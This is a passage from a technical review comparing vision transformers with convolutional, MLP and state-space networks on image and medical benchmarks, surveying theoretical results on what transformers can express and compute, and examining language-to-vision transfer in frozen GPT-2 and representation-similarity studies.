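*Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better* (2021) replaced the transformer's patch projection with a short stack of convolutions. In its tests, transformers beat convolutional networks only with both this change and large-scale pretraining. After pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a transformer with ordinary patches had an error rate of 20.6%, compared with 18.4% for a convolutional network using about the same amount of computation.

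### Swin: attention within local windows

Finding or outlining objects in a picture requires finer detail than naming its main subject. This calls for larger images and smaller patches, and full attention soon requires too much computation. *Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021), from a group at Microsoft, addresses this by making attention local. Its network cuts the image into patches of 4 by 4 pixels, groups them into windows of 7 by 7 patches, and lets each patch attend only to the 49 patches in its window.

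For an image of *h* by *w* patches, vectors of length *C* and windows of *M* by *M* patches, the costs are roughly

full attention: 4*hwC*² + 2(*hw*)²*C*

windowed attention: 4*hwC*² + 2*M*²*hwC*

The first term covers multiplication by the learned matrices and is the same in both. The second covers the scores and weighted averages, and windows reduce it by a factor of *hw*/*M*². A 224 by 224 pixel image has 56 × 56 = 3,136 patches, so the factor is 64. For a 1,280 by 800 pixel image, a typical size in object detection, the factor is about 1,300.

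Fixed windows would prevent information from crossing their borders, so every second block shifts the windows by about half their width. At three points, the network also merges each 2 by 2 group of tokens into one, so later tokens cover larger areas, as in most convolutional networks. It also adds to each attention score a learned number that depends on the distance and direction between the two patches.

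Swin reached 87.3% on ImageNet. On COCO, a standard test of object detection, it scored 58.7 for average precision, which rewards both finding objects and drawing accurate boxes around them. This beat the previous record by 2.7 points. On ADE20K, which requires a category for every pixel, it scored 53.5 for mean intersection over union (mIoU), a measure of the overlap between predicted and true regions. This beat the previous record by 3.2 points. But Swin also restored locality and a hierarchy of scales, so either of these, as well as attention, could explain its success. Liu, Lin and colleagues report that shifted windows and the hierarchy also helped networks without attention.

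### ConvNeXt: convolution with the transformer's other features

Liu, Mao and colleagues started with a ResNet-50 and added features of Swin one after another, but never attention. They called the final network ConvNeXt. The table shows the network's accuracy on ImageNet after the main steps.

| Change | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 and training recipe | 76.1 |
| Training recipe similar to that of DeiT and Swin | 78.8 |
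| Layers distributed among the stages as in Swin | 79.4 |
| Patches of 4 by 4 pixels at the input | 79.5 |
| Filters that each handle one channel, in a wider network | 80.5 |
| Blocks that expand the vectors and then shrink them, as in a transformer | 80.6 |
| Filters moved to the start of the block | 79.9 |
| Filters enlarged from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7 | 80.6 |
| Fewer nonlinear functions | 81.3 |
| Fewer normalisation layers, of the transformer's type | 81.5 |
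| Separate layers for reducing resolution | 82.0 |
| *Swin-T, for comparison* | *81.3* |

The training recipe alone contributed 2.7 of the 5.9 points. The final network used the same amount of arithmetic as Swin-T. None of the changes was new to convolutional networks, but nobody had combined them all before.

Larger versions gave similar results. After pretraining on 14 million images, the Large ConvNeXt scored 87.5% on ImageNet, against 87.3% for Swin. It also scored higher on COCO (54.8 against 53.9) and ADE20K (53.7 against 53.5).

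These tests compared convolution with windowed attention. To compare convolution with full attention, Liu, Mao and colleagues built ConvNeXts that, like a Vision Transformer, keep the same 14-by-14 grid in every block. They used more, simpler blocks to closely match the transformers' number of weights and amount of arithmetic. The small, base and large ConvNeXts scored 79.7%, 82.0% and 82.6%, while the corresponding transformers scored 79.8%, 81.8% and 82.6%. When the networks were trained on ImageNet alone, letting every patch attend to every other brought no measurable benefit over filters that cover 7 by 7 patches.

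The comparison slightly favours ConvNeXt, since its designers chose each step by its effect on ImageNet accuracy and took the transformers' scores from earlier work. A similar revision put transformers slightly ahead. In *ViT-5*, Wang and colleagues report 84.2% accuracy for their base model, and 83.8% for both the base ConvNeXt and the best earlier plain Vision Transformer. Differences of this size seem to depend mainly on which design researchers revised last.

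### MLP-Mixer: neither attention nor ordinary convolution

A Google group that included several of the Vision Transformer's inventors then removed attention without putting convolution in its place. *MLP-Mixer* (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) keeps the patches and the feed-forward network that processes each patch separately, but replaces attention with a second feed-forward network that works across patches. This second network takes the same entry from every patch's vector, such as the first entry of all 196, and turns these 196 numbers into 196 new ones. It repeats this with the same weights for each of the remaining entries.

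The weights that connect two positions in Mixer are the same for every image, unlike attention weights. Even so, the largest Mixer reached 87.94% on ImageNet after pretraining on JFT-300M, compared with 88.55% for ViT-H/14. It took less than half as long to pretrain and processed images 2.5 times as fast. Mixer did worse with less data, and a base-sized version trained on ImageNet alone scored 76.4%, about three points below a Vision Transformer trained in the same study.

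Tolstikhin and colleagues concluded that convolution and attention are each enough for good performance but that neither is necessary. They qualified the claim about convolution by noting that their network, Mixer, can be viewed as an unusual convolutional network whose filters cover the whole image.

Mixer also needs additional weights for larger images, because the size of its second feed-forward network depends on the number of patches. The researchers' method of adding these weights works only for certain image sizes. Self-attention uses the same weights for any number of tokens, which matters little for photographs of a fixed size but is a clear advantage for sentences and videos, whose length varies.

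### Convolutional networks trained on four billion images

Comparisons that used only ImageNet left open whether transformers would do better than other networks with far more data. By 2021 there were signs that other designs could perform about as well. *CoAtNet* (2021) combined convolution and attention and reached 89.8% on ImageNet, while a purely convolutional network from the NFNet family reached 89.2% with a similar training budget.

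Smith, Brock and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) studied the question with much larger compute budgets in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*. They used NFNets, a family of convolutional networks without normalisation layers that dates from about the same time as the Vision Transformer. They left the design unchanged and pretrained networks of various depths and widths on JFT-4B, Google's collection of about four billion labelled images in 30,000 categories. The training runs ranged from a quarter of a pass through the data to eight passes, and used between 400 and 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips.

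They measured each network's loss (the prediction error that training reduces) on 130,000 images it had not seen. The best losses fell along a straight line when plotted against the amount of computing used in training, with both axes logarithmic. Language-model researchers had found the same pattern in transformers. As in that work, the best way to use more computing was to increase the size of the network and the number of passes through the training data at about the same rate. Networks without attention can therefore also improve predictably with scale.

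The group then fine-tuned the networks on ImageNet. The largest, NFNet-F7+, reached 90.3% accuracy, or 90.4% when fine-tuning used several distorted copies of each image. The best earlier NFNet trained without extra data had reached 86.8%. The researchers compared their results with the accuracy of three large Vision Transformers reported in other papers, and estimated how long each transformer would take to pretrain on a TPU-v4.

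| Model | Pretraining data | TPU-v4 core-hours | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | JFT-4B | 110,000 | 90.3–90.4 |
| ViT-g/14 | JFT-3B | 120,000 (estimate) | 90.2 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | JFT-3B | 130,000 (estimate) | 90.3 |
| ViT-G/14 | JFT-3B | 280,000 (estimate) | 90.45 |

SoViT is a Vision Transformer with proportions chosen to make the best use of a given computing budget. The convolutional network matched SoViT and came within about 0.1 points of ViT-G/14 with well under half the estimated compute.

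The match is only approximate. The transformers had trained on a smaller version of the dataset, and their training recipes came from other groups. The NFNet designers had also optimised their networks for the TPU-v4, on which NFNet-F7+ needs slightly fewer core-hours than the transformers. On the older TPU-v3 it would need slightly more, about 250,000 (the paper prints "250", evidently a slip), whereas ViT-g/14 took 210,000 and SoViT 230,000.

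The accuracies are also all for ImageNet, where scores near 90% leave little room for one design to stand out. The study did not test detection, segmentation or learning without labels. Smith and colleagues were suitably cautious, concluding that there was no strong evidence that pretrained Vision Transformers outperform pretrained convolutional networks in a fair evaluation. They thought that data and computing matter most, as long as the design is sensible. They also said that transformers may have a practical advantage because similar components can serve several modalities.

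### State-space models

State-space models are a newer alternative. They read tokens in order and update a fixed-size summary at each one, which keeps computation low for long sequences. Mamba, the best-known design, was made for sequences such as text. VMamba adapts it to images by scanning the grid of patches in four directions, so that every patch receives information from patches along its row and column.

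Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla (2026), in *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?*, used such networks as vision encoders and compared them. A vision encoder is the part of a vision-language model that turns an image into tokens for the language model. They froze each encoder, connected it to the same language model, and trained the language model on the same 665,000 examples. All the encoders had learned from labelled ImageNet pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, and each supplied 196 tokens. They tested how well each combination answered questions about images and located objects from a description. MaxViT, in the table below, is a hybrid of convolution and attention.

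| Encoder | Weights (millions) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Questions | Locating objects | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 22 | 78.8 | 57.3 | 17.8 | 52.0 |
| ViT-B | 87 | 81.1 | 57.2 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| MaxViT-T | 31 | 83.4 | 58.8 | 15.8 | 53.0 |
| VMamba-T | 30 | 82.6 | 62.1 | 39.2 | 59.0 |
| VMamba-B | 80 | 83.9 | 61.4 | 27.9 | 56.9 |

VMamba was much better at locating objects, and higher ImageNet accuracy did not predict better results. Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla suggest that training on whole-image labels does little to make a Vision Transformer preserve the positions of objects, whereas VMamba's scans build the image grid into every layer. This is consistent with the original Vision Transformer, whose ImageNet accuracy depended little on position.

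Training on object detection largely removed the difference. After this training, a Vision Transformer scored 60.4 overall and the best VMamba scored 60.8, although their sizes and input shapes differed. A larger Vision Transformer scored only 51.7, but its score rose to 61.0 when the researchers added a third layer to the small network that connects the encoder to the language model. The low score had therefore come from the connecting network, though it could have been mistaken for a weakness of the encoder.

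The main limitation is that these encoders learned from ImageNet labels, while the strongest current ones learn from image captions or from unlabelled images. Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla could not find comparable state-space encoders to test. Other recent results are mixed. In *CLIMP* (2026), a system that uses Mamba for both images and text matched pictures with captions better than the transformer systems it was compared with, when trained on 1, 3 and 12 million pairs. Part of its advantage came from the text model, and these datasets are small by current standards. *RNN as Linear Transformer* (2025) reports that Mamba came close to the Vision Transformer but needed more weights. The transformer was also the most accurate on images that differed from the training data.

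### Medical scans

Medical imaging is a good test of inductive bias because expert labels are scarce and many tasks require exact outlines. Convolutional networks have remained strong there. *Benchmarking CNN-based Models against Transformer-based Models for Abdominal Multi-Organ Segmentation* (2026) found that SegResNet, a convolutional network, outlined abdominal organs better than three transformer-based models. Pretraining can change the ranking. *MedDINOv3* (2025) adapted a pretrained Vision Transformer to medical scans and compared it with nnU-Net, a convolutional system that adjusts itself to each dataset. The comparison used the Dice score, a 100-point measure of overlap. The transformer scored 2.6 and 5.5 points higher on two organ datasets, and the systems were about equal on two tumour datasets.

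The largest comparison is *nnFoundation* (Harsy, Wald and colleagues, 2026), which pretrained a convolutional network and a Vision Transformer on the same 2.1 million three-dimensional CT, MRI and PET scans from 125 sources. Both networks learned without labels, by reconstructing hidden parts of the scans. The researchers then evaluated them on 108 datasets.

The convolutional network was better at outlining structures, on average over 34 datasets. It beat nnU-Net by 1.9 Dice points and was the only pretrained model in the comparison to beat it. It was also better at detecting structures. The Vision Transformer was better at tasks that concern a whole scan, such as classifying it, finding similar scans and writing a report, and its advantage was clearest when the encoder stayed frozen. It had the best average rank in classification, but its lead over the next models, one of which was convolutional,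 was within the margin of error.

Harsy and colleagues conclude that large-scale pretraining widens the differences between the designs. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that inductive bias stops mattering once there is enough data. But 2.1 million scans is far fewer than the billions of photographs in JFT-4B, so the differences might shrink with more scans.

### DINOv3 as a transformer and as a convolutional network

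Many current vision systems start from an encoder trained on unlabelled photographs. A leading example is Meta's *DINOv3* (2025), a Vision Transformer with 6.7 billion weights. Its developers distilled it into smaller Vision Transformers and into ConvNeXts, so the two designs had the same teacher. The table gives some of the results, with arithmetic in billions of operations for a 512-by-512-pixel image. For the ADE20K scores, the developers froze the encoder and trained only a linear classifier on its output.

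| Model | Weights (millions) | Arithmetic | ImageNet, ReaL labels (%) | ADE20K (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-S | 50 | 46 | 88.7 | 44.8 |
| ViT-S | 21 | 63 | 87.0 | 47.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 | 81 | 89.2 | 46.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 | 152 | 89.4 | 47.8 |
| ViT-B | 86 | 216 | 89.3 | 51.8 |
| ViT-L | 300 | 721 | 90.2 | 54.9 |

For a given amount of computation, the ConvNeXts classified images better than the ViTs. ConvNeXt-S beat ViT-S by 1.7 points with less computation, and ConvNeXt-L matched ViT-B. The ViTs did better at segmentation, where ViT-S beat ConvNeXt-B even though it used less computation. Their lead in segmentation was even larger for a given number of weights.

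This reverses the pattern in medical scans, where convolution was better at outlining. One likely reason is that the teacher was a transformer, so students of the same design could copy its patch vectors more directly. ConvNeXt's last layer also divides an image of this size into a 16 by 16 grid, half as fine in each direction as the transformer's. The developers did not intend the two sets of results as a direct comparison, and some test settings may differ.

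The training method mattered much more than the choice of design. The same ConvNeXt-L scored 47.8 on ADE20K after learning from DINOv3 and 33.3 after learning from ImageNet labels. The gap between designs can almost vanish when researchers build a complete segmentation system around the encoder. A system built on DINOv3's largest encoder, which was kept frozen, scored 63.0 on ADE20K. One built on InternImage-H, a convolutional network with about a sixth as many weights, scored 62.9, though its developers had fine-tuned the encoder for the task.

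### The advantage that remains

Image recognition can be accurate without attention. ConvNeXt and NFNet match transformers that use similar amounts of compute on standard photographs, and Mixer comes close without computing any attention weights. When one design is clearly better, its advantage depends on the task, the training method and sometimes the chip.

The transformer keeps two advantages despite these comparisons. The first is that its output works well for many purposes with the encoder frozen, as the medical results and DINOv3 indicate, although VMamba's results show that this depends heavily on how the encoder was trained. The second is compatibility with language models. Wang and colleagues note that SigLIP 2 and Qwen3-VL, two recent vision-language systems, still use almost the original Vision Transformer for images. Their developers may prefer a design that they already know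 from text and that is about as good on images as the best alternative, even if another design is slightly better on images alone. Shared hardware and software strengthen that preference, as a later section explains.

The transformer's spread to vision is therefore good evidence that it is versatile, but poor evidence that images and text require the same kind of computation. It is still unclear whether it is also more accurate than other networks at the largest scale, because the DINOv3 ConvNeXts learned from a transformer, and none of these studies trained a convolutional or state-space network with billions of weights on unlabelled photographs by the same method as that transformer.

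## What theory proves about transformers

Theorists have proved that an attention layer can carry out the same calculation as a convolutional layer, which may help to explain why the two kinds of network often reach similar accuracy on images. More broadly, they have proved that transformers can approximate almost any function, and that there are limits to what transformers can compute in a single pass. The first two results depend on the transformer having the right weights, which training may not find.

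### Convolution with nine attention heads

Cordonnier and colleagues treated each pixel as a token and assumed relative position encoding, in which an attention score can depend on the shift in rows and columns between two pixels. They proved that a layer with K² heads can then express any convolution with K-by-K filters if the number of output channels is at most the smaller of D and E, where D is how many numbers each head produces and E is how many the whole layer produces. Ordinary transformers divide their vectors among the heads. ViT-Base divides 768 entries among 12 heads, so for a layer of that shape the proof guarantees only 64 output channels.

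The proof assigns each head to one position in the filter. A 3-by-3 filter needs nine heads, one for the central pixel and eight for its neighbours. Each head ignores the pixels' contents and scores them by position alone. If Δ is the shift assigned to the head and δ is the shift to some pixel, the pixel's score is

−α(‖δ − Δ‖² − ‖Δ‖²)

where ‖ ‖² is a squared distance and α is a positive number. The score is highest when δ = Δ. Multiplied out, it is the dot product of (‖δ‖², δ₁, δ₂) with (−α, 2αΔ₁, 2αΔ₂), so three numbers per shift are enough to encode position.

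For example, the head assigned to the pixel on the right has Δ = (0, 1). With α = 10, that pixel scores 10, the four pixels bordering it score 0, and all others score −10 or less. Softmax then gives the chosen pixel a weight of 0.9998. Increasing α brings the weight as close to 1 as desired.

The head then multiplies its pixel by learned matrices, which can equal the filter's weights at that position. The layer adds up the nine results. Here is the calculation for a filter that detects vertical edges, on a grey image with one number per pixel:

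| Head's position | Pixel value | Filter weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 10 | −1 | −10 |
| Above | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper right | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Left | 10 | −1 | −10 |
| Centre | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Lower left | 10 | −1 | −10 |
| Below | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower right | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Sum | | | 120 |

The shifts are the same wherever the central pixel is, so the layer applies the same filter across the whole image.

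*Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?* (2021) extends the theorem to the Vision Transformer, which uses patches as tokens, again with relative positions. For a filter K pixels wide and patches P pixels wide, the number of heads required is (2⌈(K − 1)/2P⌉ + 1)², where the half-brackets mean rounding up. With 16-pixel patches, nine heads are enough for any filter up to 33 pixels wide, because the filter reaches only into neighbouring patches.

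Cordonnier and colleagues also checked what heads learn in practice. Each layer of their six-layer network had nine heads, which started at random positions. During training, the heads spread out into a grid around the central pixel, and the grid was tighter in the early layers than in later ones. In another version, heads could also attend to elongated areas. The researchers removed 15 of its 54 heads because they attended either to thin strips or evenly to the whole image. Five of the six layers then had too few heads for a 3-by-3 convolution, but after further training the network recovered its accuracy of 93.4%. So attention layers learn something like convolution, but the network did not need the exact operation in the theorem.

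*ConViT* (2021) uses the construction to set up some of its attention layers as convolutions before training, which can then change them.

### Approximating any continuous function

Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019), in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, proved a much broader result. Let f be any continuous function that turns a sequence of n tokens, each with d numbers, into another sequence of the same shape, and let the inputs come from a closed and bounded region. Then for any error ε > 0, however small, there is a transformer g with learned position vectors for which

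(∫ ‖f(X) − g(X)‖ᵖ dX)^(1/p) ≤ ε

The exponent p can be any fixed number from 1 upwards. The integral adds up the error over all inputs, so g can still be far off on a small fraction of them. Each block needs only two heads of size one and a feed-forward network with four hidden units, but the number of blocks has no limit. The proof leaves out normalisation. Without position vectors, the result holds only for permutation-equivariant functions.

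The proof has three steps:

1. Divide the input region into small cubes with sides of length δ, and replace f with a function that is constant on each cube.
2. Build a simplified transformer that computes this new function. Its feed-forward layers round the input to a corner of its cube. Attention layers then give each token a number that identifies both the token and the whole sequence around it. Further feed-forward layers convert each of these numbers into the required output.
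3. Replace the simplified parts with softmax and the standard feed-forward network, at the cost of a small extra error.

The hardest part is distinguishing the same word in different contexts, which the attention layers do. Yun and colleagues give the example of "I am happy" and "I am Bob". The word "I" enters the network as the same vector in both sentences, but the target function f may require a different output for it in each.

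A small example shows how attention can give the same token different values in different sequences. Let each token be a single number, rounded to 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and compare the sequences (0, 0.25) and (0, 0.5). Each attention layer selects the tokens with one value, starting with 0, and raises them by four times the current gap between the largest and smallest tokens. In the first sequence, 0 rises by 4 × 0.25 to 1, and then 0.25 rises by 4 × 0.75 to 3.25. In the second, the tokens become 2 and 6.5. The larger number is now different for every pair of unequal starting tokens, regardless of order. A final layer adds 64 times the larger number to both tokens, which gives (209, 211.25) and (418, 422.5). The token that was 0 in both sequences is now 209 in one and 418 in the other, so a feed-forward layer can treat them differently.

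The resulting network is in effect a lookup table with an entry for every cube, and it needs on the order of n(1/δ)^(dn) layers. ViT-Base has 12 blocks and receives a standard photograph as 150,528 numbers. Dividing the range of each number into just two parts gives 2^150,528 cubes, a figure with more than 45,000 digits. Yun and colleagues show that no construction can avoid this exponential growth for arbitrary continuous functions.

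### Why universality does not single out the transformer

Much simpler networks have a similar property. As Yun and colleagues note, Cybenko in 1989 and Hornik in 1991 showed that a feed-forward network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region if the layer is wide enough. It can handle a fixed-length sequence if the tokens are joined into one long vector. *Transformers Are Universally Consistent* (2025) lists a similar result for one-dimensional convolutional networks. Universal approximation therefore cannot explain why transformers in particular have done well on so many kinds of data.

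Yun and colleagues also point out that their proof would work with any component, not just attention, that gives each token a number unique to its context. When they replaced one or two of BERT's first attention layers with convolutions, results on language tests improved, but replacing more layers made them worse.

The theorem also provides no way to find the weights. Training uses a limited number of examples, and many networks that fit those examples equally well give different outputs on other inputs. Cordonnier and colleagues' content-based network shows the gap between what a network can express and what it learns. It reached 87.1% accuracy, while a smaller version whose attention scores depended only on learned positions reached 91.8%. The larger network could have done at least as well with its additional weights set to zero, but the researchers found it harder to train, probably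 because it had more weights. The same gap appeared in the Vision Transformer experiment, where the transformer performed worse than ResNets until it had enough data.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Other theorems use circuit theory to set upper limits on what transformers can compute. A circuit is a network of logic gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with constant depth and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. The circuits may use threshold gates, which take any number of inputs and output 1 if enough of them are 1. A further condition, called uniformity, requires that a simple procedure can generate the circuit for each input length.

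*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that such circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers if its numbers have at most c log n bits, where n is the length of the input and c is a constant. For L layers, the basic version of the theorem gives a circuit depth of 3 + (9 + 2s)L, where s is the constant depth needed to add n such numbers.

The proof converts the transformer into a circuit one layer at a time. A calculation on c log n bits has only about n^c possible inputs, so a shallow circuit of polynomial size can list every case. Attention also adds up numbers from all n tokens, which threshold gates can do in constant depth. A transformer with a fixed number of layers therefore becomes a circuit of fixed depth.

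*A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) tightens the uniformity condition and shows that a logic with statements about "most positions" can describe any log-precision transformer. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the limit to far higher precision than anyone would use in practice.

One problem the limit might exclude is working out where each of five cups in a row ends up after a long list of instructions for rearranging them. This problem is complete for NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits with two-input gates whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length, so a TC⁰ solution would give one for every problem in NC¹. Most complexity theorists believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰. If it is, no fixed transformer of this kind can track the cups through lists of every length in one pass. As *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing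 and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) notes, any proof that a problem lies outside uniform TC⁰ would immediately establish a limitation of transformers.

Some much harder problems are known to lie outside it, such as deciding which player can force a win from any position in the board game Hex, on boards of every size. But these results apply to inputs that grow without bound. They don't rule out any function of a photograph cut into 196 patches, since a large enough circuit can compute any function of a fixed number of bits. The simulation argument also applies to convolutional networks of fixed depth, so it does not show that either design is more powerful.

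### How intermediate steps extend the limit

A language model writes one token at a time and takes what it has already written as input. It can therefore solve the cup problem by writing down the arrangement after each instruction. Each step uses only the last arrangement and the next instruction, and each new token adds another pass through the network.

The same idea works for any circuit. At each step, the model writes the value of one gate, using attention to retrieve that gate's inputs. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that about T such steps are enough for a circuit with T gates. With a polynomial number of steps, a transformer can therefore solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. This result also shows only that suitable weights exist, and a trained model may not choose useful steps.

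Blank tokens help less than written intermediate results. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) shows that a transformer can compute everything in TC⁰ if it receives enough blank "pause" tokens. The construction gives each gate of a TC⁰ circuit its own token. But the model still makes only one pass, so it cannot go beyond TC⁰. The original Vision Transformer also classifies an image in one pass, without writing intermediate results.

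### Complexity assumptions after the proofs of 2026

AI models settled many old questions in complexity theory in 2026, but whether TC⁰ differs from NC¹ is still open. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) catalogues the results OpenAI had released by 7 October, and none of its 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science separates the two. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described one result from that release in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), which is that randomness does not enlarge the set of problems solvable with logarithmic memory. That class contains both TC⁰ and NC¹, so the result does not separate them.

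In November, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which concerns circuits that build polynomials using addition and multiplication. Fortnow explained in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that such circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones, and that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes.

In October, OpenAI refuted a different assumption used in theory about transformers, the exponential-time hypothesis, as Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle with n variables, needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. The result also refuted a stronger version called SETH, which researchers had used to argue that no algorithm can compute attention accurately in much less than quadratic time. That argument no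 longer works, but the refutation doesn't provide a faster way to compute attention. The new 3-SAT algorithm has no practical use either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even its better version is just an exhaustive search for any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, seems to rule out a general-purpose learner. In its simplest form, the theorem is that every learning algorithm has the same average accuracy on inputs that were not in its training data, where the average gives equal weight to every possible way of labelling the inputs.

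There are 16 possible black-and-white pictures of 2 by 2 pixels. If each is labelled "yes" or "no" and an algorithm has seen the labels of 12, there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to label the other four, and each of the four is a "yes" in exactly half of them. Averaged over those 16 ways, the algorithm gets half of the four labels right whatever it guesses, whether it is a transformer, a convolutional network or a coin toss.

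The usual reply is that real data are far from uniformly random. Changing one pixel slightly almost never affects whether a photograph shows a cat, but under a random labelling it would change the answer half the time. Nearly all possible labellings have no pattern. There are 65,536 black-and-white pictures of 4 by 4 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 ways to sort them into two classes, but fewer than 2^101 of these can be described in 100 bits or less. An algorithm that favours simple patterns can do well on the problems people care about and do worse only on labellings that don't come up in practice. Goldblum and colleagues developed this reply in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023), and found that networks designed for images could also compress data from unrelated fields.

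The reply is convincing but limited. The theorem rules out a learner that is better than the others on every conceivable problem, but one design could still work well on text, images, sound and proteins if they have enough structure in common. Whether they do, and whether the transformer suits that structure better than other networks, are empirical questions.

### What remains for experiment

Theory does not yet predict how many photographs a transformer needs, or which function it will learn from them out of the many it could express. Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, December 2026) that there is "no real idea of why neural nets have the power they do".

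None of these theorems covers cross-modal transfer either. For now, the only way to find out whether weights learned from one kind of data help with another is to train a network on the first and test it on the second.

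## Transfer between language and vision in trained models

A model trained on text may do well on images, or its internal vectors may resemble those of an image model. Such results have three possible explanations. The first is the architecture, since even a transformer with random weights mixes information from different tokens. The second is that text and images reflect the same world. Sentences and photographs both show that dogs go with leashes and boats with water, and a good learner could pick up these relations from either. The third is that language entered the image model's training through captions or category labels that people wrote. Only the second explanation would give a reason to expect knowledge of things to carry over from text to vision without human help.

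### A frozen language model on other kinds of data

In its main experiment, *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* froze GPT-2's attention and feed-forward weights and trained only about 106,000 of its 117 million weights, or 0.09%. None of the trained parts passes information between tokens, so the network could relate parts of a picture to each other only through attention weights learned from text.

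The study used seven tasks. In "bit memory", the network is given five long strings of bits and must reproduce one of them from a copy with half the bits hidden. In "bit XOR", it compares two short strings position by position. In ListOps, it computes the value of nested expressions, such as the maximum of a list. It also classifies handwritten digits from MNIST and photographs from CIFAR-10. The photographs are used in two separate tasks, once as patches of 4 by 4 pixels and once in grey with a token for every pixel. In the last task, the network assigns a protein to one of 1,195 folds based on its amino acid sequence. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

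| Task | Frozen GPT-2 | Frozen Vision Transformer | Frozen transformer with random weights | Transformer trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit memory | 100 | 100 | 75.8 | 100 |
| Bit XOR | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ListOps | 38.4 | 37.4 | 34.3 | 38 |
| MNIST | 98.0 | 97.8 | 91.7 | 99.1 |
| CIFAR-10, patches | 68.2 | 72.5 | 61.7 | 70.3 |
| CIFAR-10, pixels | 38.6 | 43.0 | 36.1 | 42 |
| Protein folds | 12.7 | 7.5 | 9.3 | 9 |

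The architecture accounts for much of this. A frozen transformer with random weights classified 61.7% of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, while the best frozen random LSTM (an older design that reads tokens in order and keeps a running memory) got 43.5% right. Language training added another 2 to 7 percentage points on the five tasks that do not involve bits.

Some of that benefit had little to do with language. A network pretrained only on the bit-memory task reached 97.8% on MNIST, almost the same as GPT-2. Random weights with the same average and spread in each layer as GPT-2's reached 97.2%, which suggests that the scale of the weights accounted for most of the benefit on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, matching random weights to GPT-2's in this way lowered accuracy to 56.5%, so GPT-2's weights must have contributed something more specific than scale.

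### The same experiment with tuned learning rates

The original study used one learning rate, 0.001, for every task except protein folds. Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, repeated four of the tasks with rates from 0.000001 to 0.01 and picked the best rate for each type of network using separate validation examples. These are their average accuracies over three runs:

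| Network | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10, patches | CIFAR-10, pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random weights | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Frozen GPT-2 | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Fully trained from random weights | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| Fully trained from GPT-2's weights | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

Full training now beat freezing on all four tasks, and by more than 11 points on CIFAR-10 patches. The original learning rate happened to suit frozen networks much better than fully trained ones. On the pixel task, any lower rate would have reversed the ranking. Rothermel and colleagues also fixed an error in the ListOps code that had cut long expressions short, so their ListOps scores are not comparable with the original ones.

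Two of the earlier findings still held. Frozen GPT-2 beat the frozen random network on every task, although by only half a point on MNIST. GPT-2's weights were also a better starting point for full training on two tasks. They raised accuracy on the pixel task from 62.0% to 67.8% and helped very slightly on MNIST, but made no clear difference on the other two.

The most likely explanation for these gains is that GPT-2 had learned general ways of finding and combining distant tokens, which would be most useful on the pixel task, with its 1,024 tokens per picture. That would be real transfer, but of a way of processing sequences rather than of knowledge about the world. Such knowledge is an unlikely explanation because books don't indicate which sequence of grey values makes up a frog, and pretraining on random bits also helped with digits. Captions cannot explain the gains either, because GPT-2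 learned from text alone and the experiment used no paired images and text.

### Counting shared neighbours

A different approach is to leave both models unchanged and compare the vectors they produce. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposed that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects, which correspond here to images and text.

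Vectors from two models usually have different lengths, and their entries have no common meaning, so a direct comparison is impossible. Huh and colleagues compared neighbourhoods instead, using 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images with the closest vectors in a vision model. For its caption, they found the ten closest captions in a language model. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

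s = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nᵢ(image) ∩ Nᵢ(text)| / k

where n = 1,024, k = 10, and each N is a list of neighbours. If three of the ten images closest to a photograph of a lighthouse belong to captions that are also among the ten closest to its own caption, the photograph scores 0.3. Unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01.

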